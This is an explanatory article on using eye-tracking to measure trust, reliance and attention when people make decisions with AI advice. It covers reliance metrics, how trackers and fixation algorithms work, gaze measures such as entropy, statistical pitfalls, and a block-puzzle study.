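# Eye-tracking as a measure of trust and attention in human-AI decision making

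## What do trust, reliance and attention mean, and why look at the eyes?

Eye-tracking records where a person looks, in what order and for how long. Researchers of human-AI decision making use it to study people who get help from an AI system but make the final decision themselves, such as a radiologist whose software marks suspicious spots on a scan or a programmer whose editor suggests code. The researchers want to know whether these people check the AI's output before deciding or simply accept it.

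Suppose two people are sorting hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The AI correctly labels one review "fake", and both people click "fake". The first person read the review, noticed that it praises the hotel without any detail about the room, and agreed with the label. The second read only the label. A log of their answers would show that both followed the advice and answered correctly. The difference would show in their answers only when the AI is wrong, because the first person then has a chance of noticing the error and the second has almost none.

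The AI's label is the advice. The text of the review is the evidence, meaning the information a person could use to decide without the AI. The first person compares the two before accepting the advice, which is verification, while the second person accepts the advice without comparing them, which is deference.

### Trust and reliance

The second person is not necessarily the one who trusts the AI, because trust and reliance are different things. The standard definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, process controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the advice shape the decision.

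Other researchers have used the word "trust" for an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See kept these apart with a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, so calling the behaviour "trust" attributes the effects of these other factors to trust. *Trust Us*, an analysis of the two definitions that researchers cite most, similarly links attitude to intention by describing people's willingness to depend on a system as the result of weighing their trust in it against the risk they perceive.

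Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. A person relies appropriately when they tell right advice from wrong and follow only the right advice.

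Automation bias and complacency describe how over-reliance comes about. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without seeking or weighing contrary information. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the seriousness of its errors warrant. A low rate of checking therefore does not prove complacency. Someone who glances at one in fifty outputs of a very reliable system, where a mistake wastes a few seconds, may be monitoring it about as much as they should.

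Trust and reliance often go together, but a person can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still judges the adviser's advice to be the best option available. A client can also trust the adviser but think a particular recommendation is mistaken. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured how they reacted. In that study, trust ratings fell after the errors, and reliance fell less. One experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, though newer correlational data are consistent with it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI did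 follow its recommendations more often (r = .425), but the self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what people did. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence also reported relying on the AI less.

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine, because a machine has no goodwill or obligations. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this dispute by treating reliance as the basic relation and trust as a quantifiable property of it. In his view, roughly, people trust a system more if they can rely on it appropriately while monitoring it less. The time a user spends looking at the evidence would then come close to measuring trust itself. On Lee and See's account, it is at best an indirect sign of trust that also reflects workload, habit and self-doubt.

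### What questionnaires and decisions can show

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Schemmer and colleagues had people rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy". Answers to the four statements were highly consistent. But people rated them only once, after 16 decisions, so the score cannot show in which decisions a person checked the advice. A high score may also reflect little more than the system's tendency to agree with its user, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

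Researchers measure reliance from people's decisions. Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported the accuracy of the final decisions. Eight reported the agreement rate, which is the share of final decisions that match the advice, and eight reported the switch rate, which is the share of decisions that a person changes after seeing the advice. Neither rate accounts for whether the advice was right. The agreement rate also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the AI.

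Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of ratios to repair this. The person first decides alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. The researcher sets aside every case in which the first decision already matched the advice, because such a case cannot reveal whom the person relied on, and sorts the rest:

- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched, divided by all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right.
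- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm, divided by all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI. In 50 of them, the user's first answer matches the advice and the user keeps it. In another 30, the user is wrong at first and the AI is right. The user switches in 21 of these, so relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 0.70. In the last 20, the user is right at first and the AI is wrong. The user keeps the first answer in 12 of these, so relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 0.60. The 9 cases where the user kept a wrong answer are under-reliance, and the 8 where the user switched to a wrong answer are over-reliance.

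This user's agreement rate is 79% and the switch rate is 29%. A second user who switched to right advice in 12 of the 30 cases and to wrong advice in 17 of the 20 would have the same agreement and switch rates. But this second user's ratios would be 0.40 and 0.15, which show that the AI mostly harmed this user.

Even so, neither ratio shows whether the user checked anything. Someone who switched at random would move to right and wrong advice equally often, and the two ratios would add up to about 1. The first user's ratios add up to 1.30, so this user did separate right advice from wrong to some degree. The user may have reread the evidence each time, or may have switched whenever the first answer felt like a guess. Switching on guesses also produces more good switches than bad ones, as long as guesses are wrong more often than confident answers, and it doesn't require a second look at the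 evidence.

The same sum helps interpret the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues first tried the ratios. In it, 199 people judged hotel reviews with advice from a real text classifier, and the reviews were chosen so that half of the advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI's judgment. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% and 69.5%). Average trust was nearly the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two ratios in the group without highlights add up to 1.01, which is what one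 would expect if people seldom switched and did so regardless of whether the advice was right.

Keeping the two ratios separate is useful because a gain in one can come with a loss in the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that contained examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A combined score can hide this kind of trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). The paper warns against taking the gain to mean that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

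Calculating the two ratios requires people to make a first decision before they see any advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some form of this decide-first design. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledged that studying the evidence before seeing advice may reduce over-reliance or anchor people to their first answer. Because the design prompts people to look at the evidence, it can't show whether they would have done so unprompted.

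Planting errors in an AI's advice removes the need for a first decision. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* that organisations occasionally impair an AI assistant in secret to see whether its users notice, much as companies test their staff with fake scam emails. In their example, a language model with a hidden instruction to mislead tells a medical student that wide splitting of the second heart sound points to aortic stenosis. The model normally gives the right answer, an atrial septal defect. The student passes the drill by reporting the mistake, and may be over-reliant if they don't.

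Failing a drill with a planted error may indicate over-reliance, but it doesn't prove it. Hunter and colleagues count someone as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A student who has never heard of the medical sign needed to spot the error would fail however carefully they checked, and one who knows the answer by heart would pass without checking anything. The drills also risk letting a planted error slip through to a patient, and staff who expect tricks may start rejecting good advice. For nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would confine the drills to a training environment. Their proposal is still a design, illustrated with a hypothetical medical case, and there are no trial data.

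### Why the eyes might help

All these measures record only the answer a person gives or what the person says about it afterwards. Eye-tracking records where the person looks in the seconds before the answer. Gaze is informative because the eye sees fine detail only at the centre of the visual field, where the image falls on the fovea, a small pit in the retina. Further out, people can notice that a panel is there or that it has changed colour, but they cannot read it, so they move their eyes to look at one spot after another.

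The eye stays nearly still on one spot, usually for a few tenths of a second, which is called a fixation, and then jumps to the next, which is called a saccade. According to Reading Rockets' *Eye movements and reading*, a fixation on a content word in ordinary reading lasts about a quarter of a second and takes in some seven to nine letters to the right of the point of fixation and three or four to the left. Because this window is narrow, a recording of fixations shows fairly well which words a reader could have taken in.

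The optics of the eye limit people to reading what they look at, but whether they are thinking about what they look at is a question about the mind. Psychologists of reading made their assumptions about this explicit. In *A theory of reading* (1980), Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter based their model on the eye-mind assumption, that people are processing what they are fixating, and the immediacy assumption, that readers interpret each word as soon as they reach it. If readers work on a word only while looking at it, and finish before moving on, then the time they spend looking at it measures how long that mental work took.

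*Real Reading Behavior* (Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, 1980) describes 14 students who read 15 passages of about 140 words each from the science pages of *Newsweek* and *Time*. The students looked longer at long and rare words, and longer at topics and definitions than at less important parts. A full stop added about 73 milliseconds to their looking time.

Readers look longer at rare words, evidently because those words take more work to understand. *Reading Disappearing Text* describes a test in which each word vanished 60 milliseconds after the reader's eye landed on it, so that looking longer could bring in nothing more. Readers still stayed longer on the spot where a rare word had been. This result counts against the idea that the eyes move at a roughly steady pace that readers set for the text as a whole, and against the idea that rare words take longer simply because they are harder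 to see.

But the strict form of the assumption is too strong, even for reading. Readers often skip short or predictable words, as Rayner, Slattery and colleagues (2011) showed in *Eye movements and word skipping during reading*, and still understand the sentence. They can also move their eyes along the lines while thinking about something else.

A long look is also harder to interpret on a screen with AI advice than in a magazine passage. Just and Carpenter's readers had one text and one task, so a long pause on a word had fairly few possible explanations. A person shown a review, the AI's label and some highlighted words may look at the label for a long time because they are adopting it, comparing it with the text, or doubting it.

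A recording of the two people with the fake hotel review would show that one looked at the text and the other never did. We can be more confident that the second person did not check the advice, because they could not compare it with a text they had not read. The first person could have checked it, but we cannot tell from the recording alone whether they did.

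## How does an eye recording become a measure of attention?

Several steps of calculation turn an eye recording into evidence that one person read the hotel review and another did not. A camera films the eyes, and software estimates from each image where on the screen the person is looking, then groups these estimates into fixations. The researcher divides the display into areas of interest (AOIs), such as the advice panel and the evidence panel, and adds up the fixations in each. An error at any of these steps can be mistaken for a change in attention.

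### From the camera to a point on the screen

Most laboratory eye trackers sit just below the monitor and shine invisible infrared light at the eyes, which makes a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The tracker follows this reflection and the centre of the pupil, and calculates the direction of gaze from their relative positions (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). Some set-ups use a chin rest to keep the head still, while others tolerate small movements. Infrared trackers typically take 100 to 1,000 samples a second, according to *Comparing effect latencies in the visual world paradigm* (2026), though some cheaper models take 60.

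Eye-tracking glasses have small cameras aimed at the eyes and another that films the scene ahead. They suit people who move around, such as a nurse who walks between a patient and a monitor. But they record gaze as a position in the scene video, which shifts as the wearer moves, so the researcher must find the monitor in the video before working out which panel the nurse looked at. Head movements also make fixations harder to detect, because someone can keep looking at one spot while turning their head. *The impact of presentation modes on mental rotation processing* (2024) reports an experiment that needed an extra detection rule for this reason.

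Webcam trackers use an ordinary camera and no infrared light. They usually record about 30 images a second, and the software estimates gaze from the appearance of the eyes and face under the room's existing lighting.

All these trackers normally need calibration. The person looks at a series of dots, and the software uses the recordings to map the image of the eye to positions on the screen. The researcher can then show more dots and measure how far the estimated gaze falls from each one. The average distance is the tracker's accuracy. Its precision is how closely successive estimates agree while the eye is still. A tracker can be precise but inaccurate if its estimates cluster tightly a centimetre to the right of the dot.

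Researchers give an eye tracker's accuracy in degrees of visual angle, because the same error in the estimated direction of gaze covers more of the screen when the person sits further away. The error on the screen is roughly the viewing distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle, so an error of 1 degree at 65 cm is about 1.1 cm. That is enough for a fixation on the last line of the evidence to be recorded in an advice panel just below it. A good laboratory tracker has an average error of about half a degree, or 0.6 cm at this distance.

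Trackers also lose data when people blink, turn away or sit badly. Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*, give the example of a tracker that should deliver 250 samples a second but delivers only 225 usable ones, a data loss of 10%. Over a 15-second decision, that adds up to 1.5 seconds. Scattered losses may not matter much, but if they come in one gap, the person could have glanced at the evidence without the tracker recording it. A tracker that often loses the eye when people look at the bottom of the screen would also make them seem to neglect whatever the researcher put there.

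### How accurate are webcams?

Webcams let researchers test hundreds of people at home, but their accuracy varies widely with the software. WebGazer, a free program that runs in a web browser, had an average error of 4.17 degrees in its developers' test. *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking* (Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis, 2026) reports average errors of about 10 to 14 degrees in 20 people under various settings. With 18 calibration dots and five seconds to look at each target, the error was 10.3 degrees, or about 7.6 cm on a laptop screen 28.8 cm wide. The study used the 2016 version of WebGazer on a single laptop, so its figures may not apply to newer versions or other computers.

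Commercial software can be more accurate. An earlier evaluation of one platform, Labvanced, had found an average error of about 1.4 degrees. Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues tested it again in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* (2026). In their first experiment, 42 people read sentences while a webcam and a laboratory tracker recorded the same eyes. The horizontal positions from the two devices differed by only 0.25 degrees on average, mainly because errors to the left and right cancelled out. The standard deviation of the difference was about 5 degrees, so individual samples were often far off.

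Although the letters in this experiment were about 2 cm wide to allow for the webcam's errors, the two devices still recorded different reading behaviour. Readers skipped 18% of the rare words that the experiment focused on in the laboratory recording, but 53% in the webcam recording. First fixations on these words averaged 190 milliseconds in the laboratory recording and 281 in the webcam recording. Serrano-Carot and colleagues suggest that the noisier webcam data hid small eye movements, so the software merged neighbouring fixations into fewer, longer ones.

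With enough data, webcams can still reveal differences between conditions. When 66 people did the same reading task at home, Serrano-Carot and colleagues found that they looked longer at rare words than at common ones, as readers do in the laboratory. Averaging over many people and sentences reduces random error, but it does not help a researcher who wants to know whether a particular person read a particular word of the evidence before accepting the advice.

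Webcam eye-tracking is better suited to large, well-separated panels than to single words. Reed (2026), in *LLM-Supported Decisions*, used a webcam in a pilot study of people judging whether web addresses were safe, and reported that they looked more at guidance-related content when an AI gave guidance. A webcam can support this kind of comparison if its error in locating gaze is small relative to the panels. Timing needs more caution. Serrano-Carot and colleagues cite two comparisons in which effects on gaze appeared roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds later with WebGazer than in the laboratory.

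### From samples to fixations

The tracker outputs a list of samples, each with a time and a screen position. Software usually finds the fixations in this list with a rule about either how fast the eye moves or how widely the samples are spread.

The velocity-threshold method, I-VT, classifies gaze samples by how fast the eye is moving. The software calculates this speed by dividing the angle between each sample and the next by the time between them. At 60 samples a second, a shift of 0.5 degrees between samples gives a speed of 0.5 × 60 = 30 degrees a second, which is a common threshold. The software labels samples below the threshold as part of a fixation and faster ones as part of a saccade. It then groups neighbouring fixation samples and usually discards groups shorter than a minimum duration.

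The same threshold can give quite different results on another tracker. At 1,000 samples a second, a shift of only 0.03 degrees between samples is a speed of 30 degrees a second, so slight measurement noise can look like a saccade unless the researcher smooths the data first. Slow sampling can instead hide real saccades. *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention* (2026) used a webcam platform that takes about 30 samples a second and has a default threshold of 150 degrees a second. At these settings, gaze can move by up to 5 degrees between samples, or almost 6 cm at a distance of 65 cm, before the software counts a saccade. The platform also limits fixations to 400 milliseconds, so it cuts short or splits any longer ones. The paper acknowledges that this could hide differences in fixation duration, since people are more likely to make long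 fixations when a task is hard.

The dispersion-threshold method, I-DT, starts from the fact that samples from a fixation lie close together. The software takes a short run of samples and calculates its dispersion:

D = [max(x) − min(x)] + [max(y) − min(y)]

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical positions of gaze. If D is below the threshold, the samples belong to a fixation, and the software keeps adding samples until D exceeds the threshold. *Review and Evaluation of Eye Movement Event Detection Algorithms* (2022) gives typical thresholds of 0.5 to 1 degree, with a minimum duration of 100 to 200 milliseconds. Suppose that over 100 milliseconds, gaze varies by 0.4 degrees horizontally and 0.3 degrees vertically. The dispersion D is 0.7 degrees, so these samples form a fixation with a threshold of 1 degree but not with one of 0.5 degrees.

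In *Systematic classification differences across eye movement detection algorithms*, Nir and Deouell (2026) compared seven algorithms with human experts' hand labelling. In one set of recordings of people looking at pictures, the velocity-based I-VT found 92% of the fixation starts that an expert had marked, and the dispersion-based I-DT found 39%. In another set, from a different tracker, the dispersion methods did better than the simple velocity methods on most measures, with the same settings. An algorithm that adapts its velocity threshold to the noise in each recording detected fixations at least as well as the others in both sets. Researchers therefore have no universal reason to prefer I-VT or I-DT, and a setting that works on one tracker may fail on another.

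This makes it risky to borrow a cut-off for fixation duration from another experiment. *GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalikli and Khamis, 2025) presents a coding assistant that treats an average fixation longer than 241 milliseconds as a sign that the programmer may be struggling, a figure taken from an earlier study of novice programmers. The readers in Serrano-Carot and colleagues' study fell below that value on one device and above it on the other, even though the same people were reading the same text.

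### What the measures mean

Once the software has found the fixations, the researcher assigns each one to an AOI and calculates the measures below. Many of the interpretations in the table come from Brunyé and colleagues.

| Measure | Definition | Usual interpretation | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | Number of fixations in an AOI | Interest in the content, or difficulty with it | Length of the text, size of the AOI |
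| Mean fixation duration | Total fixation time in an AOI divided by the number of fixations there | Effort or depth of processing | Rare words, task difficulty, fatigue, detection settings |
| Dwell share | Fixation time in an AOI divided by total fixation time | Share of attention | Size and text length of this AOI and all the others |
| Time to first fixation | Time from the appearance of an AOI to the first fixation in it | How quickly it attracts attention | Position, brightness, reading order |
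| Transitions | Number of moves from one AOI to another | Comparison of their contents | Distance between panels, forgetting, trial length |
| Stationary entropy | How evenly looking is spread over the AOIs | Broad or narrow attention | Number and size of AOIs |
| Transition entropy | How hard it is to predict the AOI of the next fixation | Systematic or haphazard scanning | Layout, task demands, number of AOIs |
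| Pupil diameter | Width of the pupil, usually compared with a baseline | Mental effort or arousal | Brightness, fatigue, caffeine |
| Blink rate | Number of blinks per minute | Lower rates suggest more effort or alertness | Fatigue, dry air, contact lenses |

Mean fixation duration needs careful interpretation, because a long fixation may mean that a person is struggling or that they are examining something properly. Borchers, Eder and colleagues (2023), in *A time slice analysis of dentistry students' visual search strategies*, recorded 107 dentistry students as they searched X-rays of the jaw for anomalies. They expected long fixations on an anomaly early in the search to signal overload and go with worse performance, but longer fixations went with better performance at every stage.

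Pupil diameter is even easier to misread. The pupil widens when people concentrate, but it also widens in dim light. Looking from a dark X-ray to advice on a white panel can shrink the pupil however hard the person is thinking. Borchers and colleagues kept the lighting constant and showed a small cross for two seconds before each X-ray. They subtracted the pupil size during the cross, the baseline, from the size during the search. Elfares and colleagues took their baseline from the first 60 milliseconds of each coding session, which leaves much less time for random variation to average out. Subtracting a baseline removes stable differences between people, but it doesn't correct for changes in brightness during the trial.

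People may blink less when mental work is harder, and they tend to blink more when they are tired. Someone who is both tired and working hard may therefore have a normal blink rate.

### One decision, worked through

Suppose a person spends 15 seconds of fixation time on one decision: 9 seconds on the evidence, 3 on the advice and 3 on the panel where they enter the answer. The dwell shares are 9/15 = 0.60 for the evidence and 3/15 = 0.20 each for the advice and the answer panel.

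The raw share is biased toward large areas, because even someone looking at random points on the screen would look at them more. If the advice panel fills a tenth of the display, random looking would give it a share of 0.10, and its observed share of 0.20 is twice that. If the evidence fills half the display, its observed share of 0.60 is 1.2 times the 0.50 expected from random looking. A study of AI support in intensive care made a similar correction for visual area.

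People don't look at random points when they read, and reading time grows with the length of a text as well as its area, so figures corrected only for area can make it seem that the person favoured the advice. If the evidence has 36 words and the advice has 12, this person spent a quarter of a second per word on each, so by this measure the advice received no extra attention. Correcting for words makes more sense when the panels contain text, while correcting for area may be better for parts of an image.

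The dwell share also says nothing about order. Suppose each fixation lasts a quarter of a second, so that the person makes 36 fixations on the evidence, 12 on the advice and 12 on the answer panel. They could reach these totals in two ways:

- Straight through: 9 seconds on the evidence, 3 on the advice, 3 on the answer panel.
- Back and forth: 3 seconds on the evidence and 1 on the advice, three times over, then 3 seconds on the answer panel.

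| Measure | Straight through | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell share of the advice | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fixations on the advice | 12 | 12 |
| Time to first fixation on the advice | 9 s | 3 s |
| Transitions between evidence and advice | 1 | 5 |
| Stationary entropy | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Transition entropy | 0.19 bits | 0.46 bits |

We would expect a person who checks the advice against the evidence to go back and forth between them. But this person may have returned to the evidence because they had lost their place, and the person who went straight through may have remembered the evidence well enough to compare it with the advice without looking again. Still, the five transitions distinguish the two cases, which have the same dwell share.

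### Entropy

The two entropies in the table summarise the pattern of looking in a single number. Maeng and Itoh (2025), in *Effects of Threat Visibility and Geographic Knowledge on Attention Allocation*, give the standard formulas:

Stationary entropy: Hs = −Σᵢ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ

Transition entropy: Ht = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here πᵢ is the share of looking that falls in AOI i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that a fixation in AOI i is followed by one in AOI j. Strictly, πᵢ is the long-run probability of being in AOI i, but for a short trial like this one we can use the observed dwell share.

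The shares of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 give a stationary entropy of 0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464 = 1.37 bits. The maximum for three AOIs is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, when the person looks at all three equally. The minimum is 0, when they look at only one. Both orders of looking give the same result because the formula uses only the shares.

Transition entropy depends on which area a person looks at next, given where they are looking now. For the person who goes back and forth, 33 of the 36 fixations on the evidence lead to another there and 3 lead to the advice, which gives 0.414 bits. Of the 12 fixations on the advice, 9 lead to another there, 2 to the evidence and 1 to the answer panel, which gives 1.041 bits. Fixations on the answer panel always lead to another there, which gives 0 bits. Weighting these values by the dwell shares gives 0.60 × 0.414 + 0.20 × 1.041 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.46 bits.

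Some researchers count only moves between different AOIs, which would reduce the result to 0.18 bits for going back and forth and to 0 for going straight through. Readers therefore cannot compare entropies from two papers unless both define a transition the same way.

Transition entropy does not measure how much a person checks the advice against the evidence. Someone who strictly alternated between one fixation on the evidence and one on the advice would have a transition entropy of 0, the same as someone who never looked away from the advice, because every move would be predictable.

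Experiments have found that entropy changes with the demands of a task. In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (Cui, Sato and colleagues, 2024), people did a tracking task while monitoring a system and handling communications. Both entropies fell when the tracking task needed more continuous monitoring. Cui and colleagues used these measures because the percentage of time spent looking at each area does not show how attention shifts between areas.

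The same change in entropy can mean different things in different tasks. Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, found that drivers who understood their surroundings better spread their gaze over more areas when they took over from an automated car. *Structural Coupling Between Shannon Entropy and Dwell-Time Entropy* (2026) describes the reverse in nuclear power plant emergencies, where operators who understood the situation better had lower entropy, perhaps because they focused on the important displays. An entropy value is hard to interpret without knowing where a competent person would look in that task.

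### The analyst's choices

Researchers have to decide where each AOI ends. A fixation half a centimetre outside the advice panel counts as a look at the background if the border follows the panel's edge, but as a look at the advice if the border includes a 1 cm margin. An error of 1 degree at a viewing distance of 65 cm is about 1.1 cm on the screen, so a gap of about 2.2 cm between panels leaves room for a margin of that size around each. When parts of the display are too close together to separate, researchers can merge them into one AOI, as Borchers and colleagues did with neighbouring anomalies on the X-rays.

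Areas of interest (AOIs) are harder to use when content moves. *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* (2025) describes a display for nuclear accidents with hundreds of changing elements. The researchers abandoned AOIs and measured how widely gaze spread over the whole screen. Text that an AI writes while a person reads poses a similar problem, because the lines may move as the answer grows.

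The choice of time window also affects the result. If the advice appears 5 seconds into a trial, counting from the start favours the evidence, because there is no advice to look at for those 5 seconds. Borchers and colleagues compared the first and last 30 seconds of each 90-second search, and also divided the search into nine slices. The slices showed changes towards the end that the longer windows had hidden, but each slice contained less data. Ding and colleagues found a linear relationship between entropy and drivers' awareness in only one of three time windows, the one after the driver had noticed the hazard.

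With so many measures, AOIs and windows to choose from, some differences will reach statistical significance by chance. Maeng and Itoh recorded 40 people who supervised a simulated drone during four emergencies. They tested for seven effects on each of the two entropies, and none was significant. They then tested four transition probabilities across the emergencies, and two gave the same significant result (p = .004). If these 18 tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

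The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 18 tests, the threshold would be .05/18 = .0028, and Maeng and Itoh's result would not meet it. However, they had predicted that the type of emergency would affect transitions, so their finding deserves more weight than one from an open-ended search. The correction is also stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as these did. The finding still needs replication. Researchers can avoid much of this doubt by registering their main measure and analysis in advance, as Borchers and colleagues did.

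Repeated decisions by the same person can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose 30 people each make 40 decisions, half of them with explanations of the advice and half without any. If each person works in only one of these conditions, the 1,200 decisions are not 1,200 independent observations, because someone who tends to look at the advice for a long time will do so again and again. A standard formula gives the effective number of observations as

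N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the total number of decisions, m is the number per person and ρ is the proportion of the variation that comes from stable differences between people. If ρ is 0.3, the effective number is 1,200 / (1 + 39 × 0.3), or about 94. An analysis that treats all 1,200 decisions as independent will be far too confident about the effect of explanations.

A mixed model deals with this by estimating how much people differ in their usual looking time and in their response to the experimental condition. Differences between materials need the same treatment, since some hotel reviews take longer to judge than others. Serrano-Carot and colleagues used a mixed model to account for differences between readers and between sentences. They also changed a detection setting for the home recordings, because their laboratory setting produced too few fixations and made them too long. The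 change was reasonable, and because they reported it, other researchers can test whether it affected the result.

Dunn and colleagues list 12 things that every eye-tracking study should report, including the sampling rate, calibration, measurement uncertainty, processing steps and data loss. Studies that report positions on a screen should also give the distance between the person and the monitor. The guideline builds on a longer review of how such details affect the data. The journal later retracted that review (Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues, *Retraction Note*, 2024). The checklist is still useful because readers need these details to repeat or judge an experiment.

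Many papers don't fully report how they recorded and processed eye movements. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026) reviewed 23 studies of how people look at material produced by AI. Eleven described their calibration adequately, nine clearly identified the algorithm that found the fixations, and seven gave its numerical thresholds in full. Seven fully explained how they handled missing data. Without the thresholds, readers cannot tell how much a reported fixation duration depends on the software's settings.

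## Does looking longer at the AI's advice mean relying on it?

In *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, Cao and Huang (2022) tested the simplest way to infer reliance from an eye recording, which is to assume that people who look longer at the advice rely on it more. The dwell share of the advice rose slightly with reliance and hardly at all with trust, although they had expected it to rise with both. Many participants described looking at the advice to check their own answers against it.

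### The block puzzles

Each puzzle showed a picture of a structure of 15 coloured cubes, and participants had to work out what it looked like from directly above or below. They answered by colouring squares on a 4 × 4 grid to the right of the picture. Another grid on the left stayed empty until they had coloured four squares, about half the answer, and then showed the AI's suggestion. Cao and Huang delayed the advice so that people would form their own opinion first.

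Each participant solved ten puzzles, alternating between the two views. Cao and Huang chose the AI's errors in advance and randomly assigned each person to an AI with high, medium or low accuracy. The high-accuracy AI got every square right. The medium-accuracy AI made one small mistake, such as a wrong colour, in four of the ten puzzles. The low-accuracy AI got at least four squares wrong in every puzzle. Participants didn't know which AI they had and weren't told whether their answers were right. After each puzzle, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the suggestion and how much they had trusted it.

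Of the 42 people who took part, two left early and five moved out of the tracker's range too often. The analysis covered the other 35 people and 347 of their puzzles.

| | High-accuracy AI | Medium-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares the AI got right | 100% | 97.5% | 49.4% |
| Squares where the final answer matched the advice | 98% | 90% | 55% |
| Self-reported reliance (1–7) | 4.68 | 3.58 | 2.53 |
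| Self-reported trust (1–7) | 6.19 | 4.29 | 2.30 |
| Dwell share of the advice, first half of the time after it appeared | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Dwell share of the advice, second half | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

People with a worse AI agreed with it and trusted it much less, but they looked at its advice for nearly as long. The overall difference in dwell share between the three groups was not significant (p = .49), though groups of 10 to 14 people are too small to rule out a modest difference. Still, dwell share alone would have given little indication of whether someone was working with a perfect AI or a bad one.

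### How strong is the link?

Cao and Huang then calculated how dwell share varied with the other measures from puzzle to puzzle, separately for each view:

| Correlation of the advice's dwell share with | View from below | View from above |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the advice | .19 | .19 |
| Self-reported reliance | .37 | .30 |
| Self-reported trust | .04 | .07 |

Dwell share's correlation with agreement was statistically significant but weak (.19), though the paper calls it strong. Its square is .036, so dwell share accounted for less than 4% of the variation in agreement. The correlations with self-reported reliance, which the paper also calls strong, were statistically significant too, and the equivalent figures for them are about 14% and 9%.

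These correlations also pool puzzles from different people. Suppose Ana spends about a quarter of her time looking at the advice and matches nearly all of it, while Ben spends a twentieth of his time on it and matches less. Their pooled puzzles would show a positive correlation even if neither agreed more on the puzzles where they looked longer. That correlation would not help a system detect when Ana was relying on the AI. The AI's accuracy could have a similar effect. The group with the low-accuracy AI agreed with its advice least and also looked at it slightly less towards the end, so some of the correlation may come from differences between the groups.

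Pooling also makes the p-values too small. The earlier formula for repeated decisions gives a rough estimate of how much, if ρ is now the proportion of the variation in dwell share that comes from stable differences between people, multiplied by the same proportion for agreement. If these proportions are 0.5 and 0.6, ρ is 0.3. The 174 puzzles seen from below, about five per person, are then equivalent to 174 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 79 independent observations. With 79 observations, a correlation of .19 has a p-value of about .09, compared with the .011 that Cao and Huang reported. On the same assumptions, the correlations with self-reported reliance would remain significant.

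Agreement is a poor measure of reliance in this experiment. Someone who ignored the AI and solved every puzzle perfectly would match 100% of the high-accuracy AI's squares, 97.5% of the medium-accuracy AI's and 49.4% of the low-accuracy AI's. The actual figures were close to these, at 98%, 90% and 55%, so agreement mostly followed the AI's accuracy.

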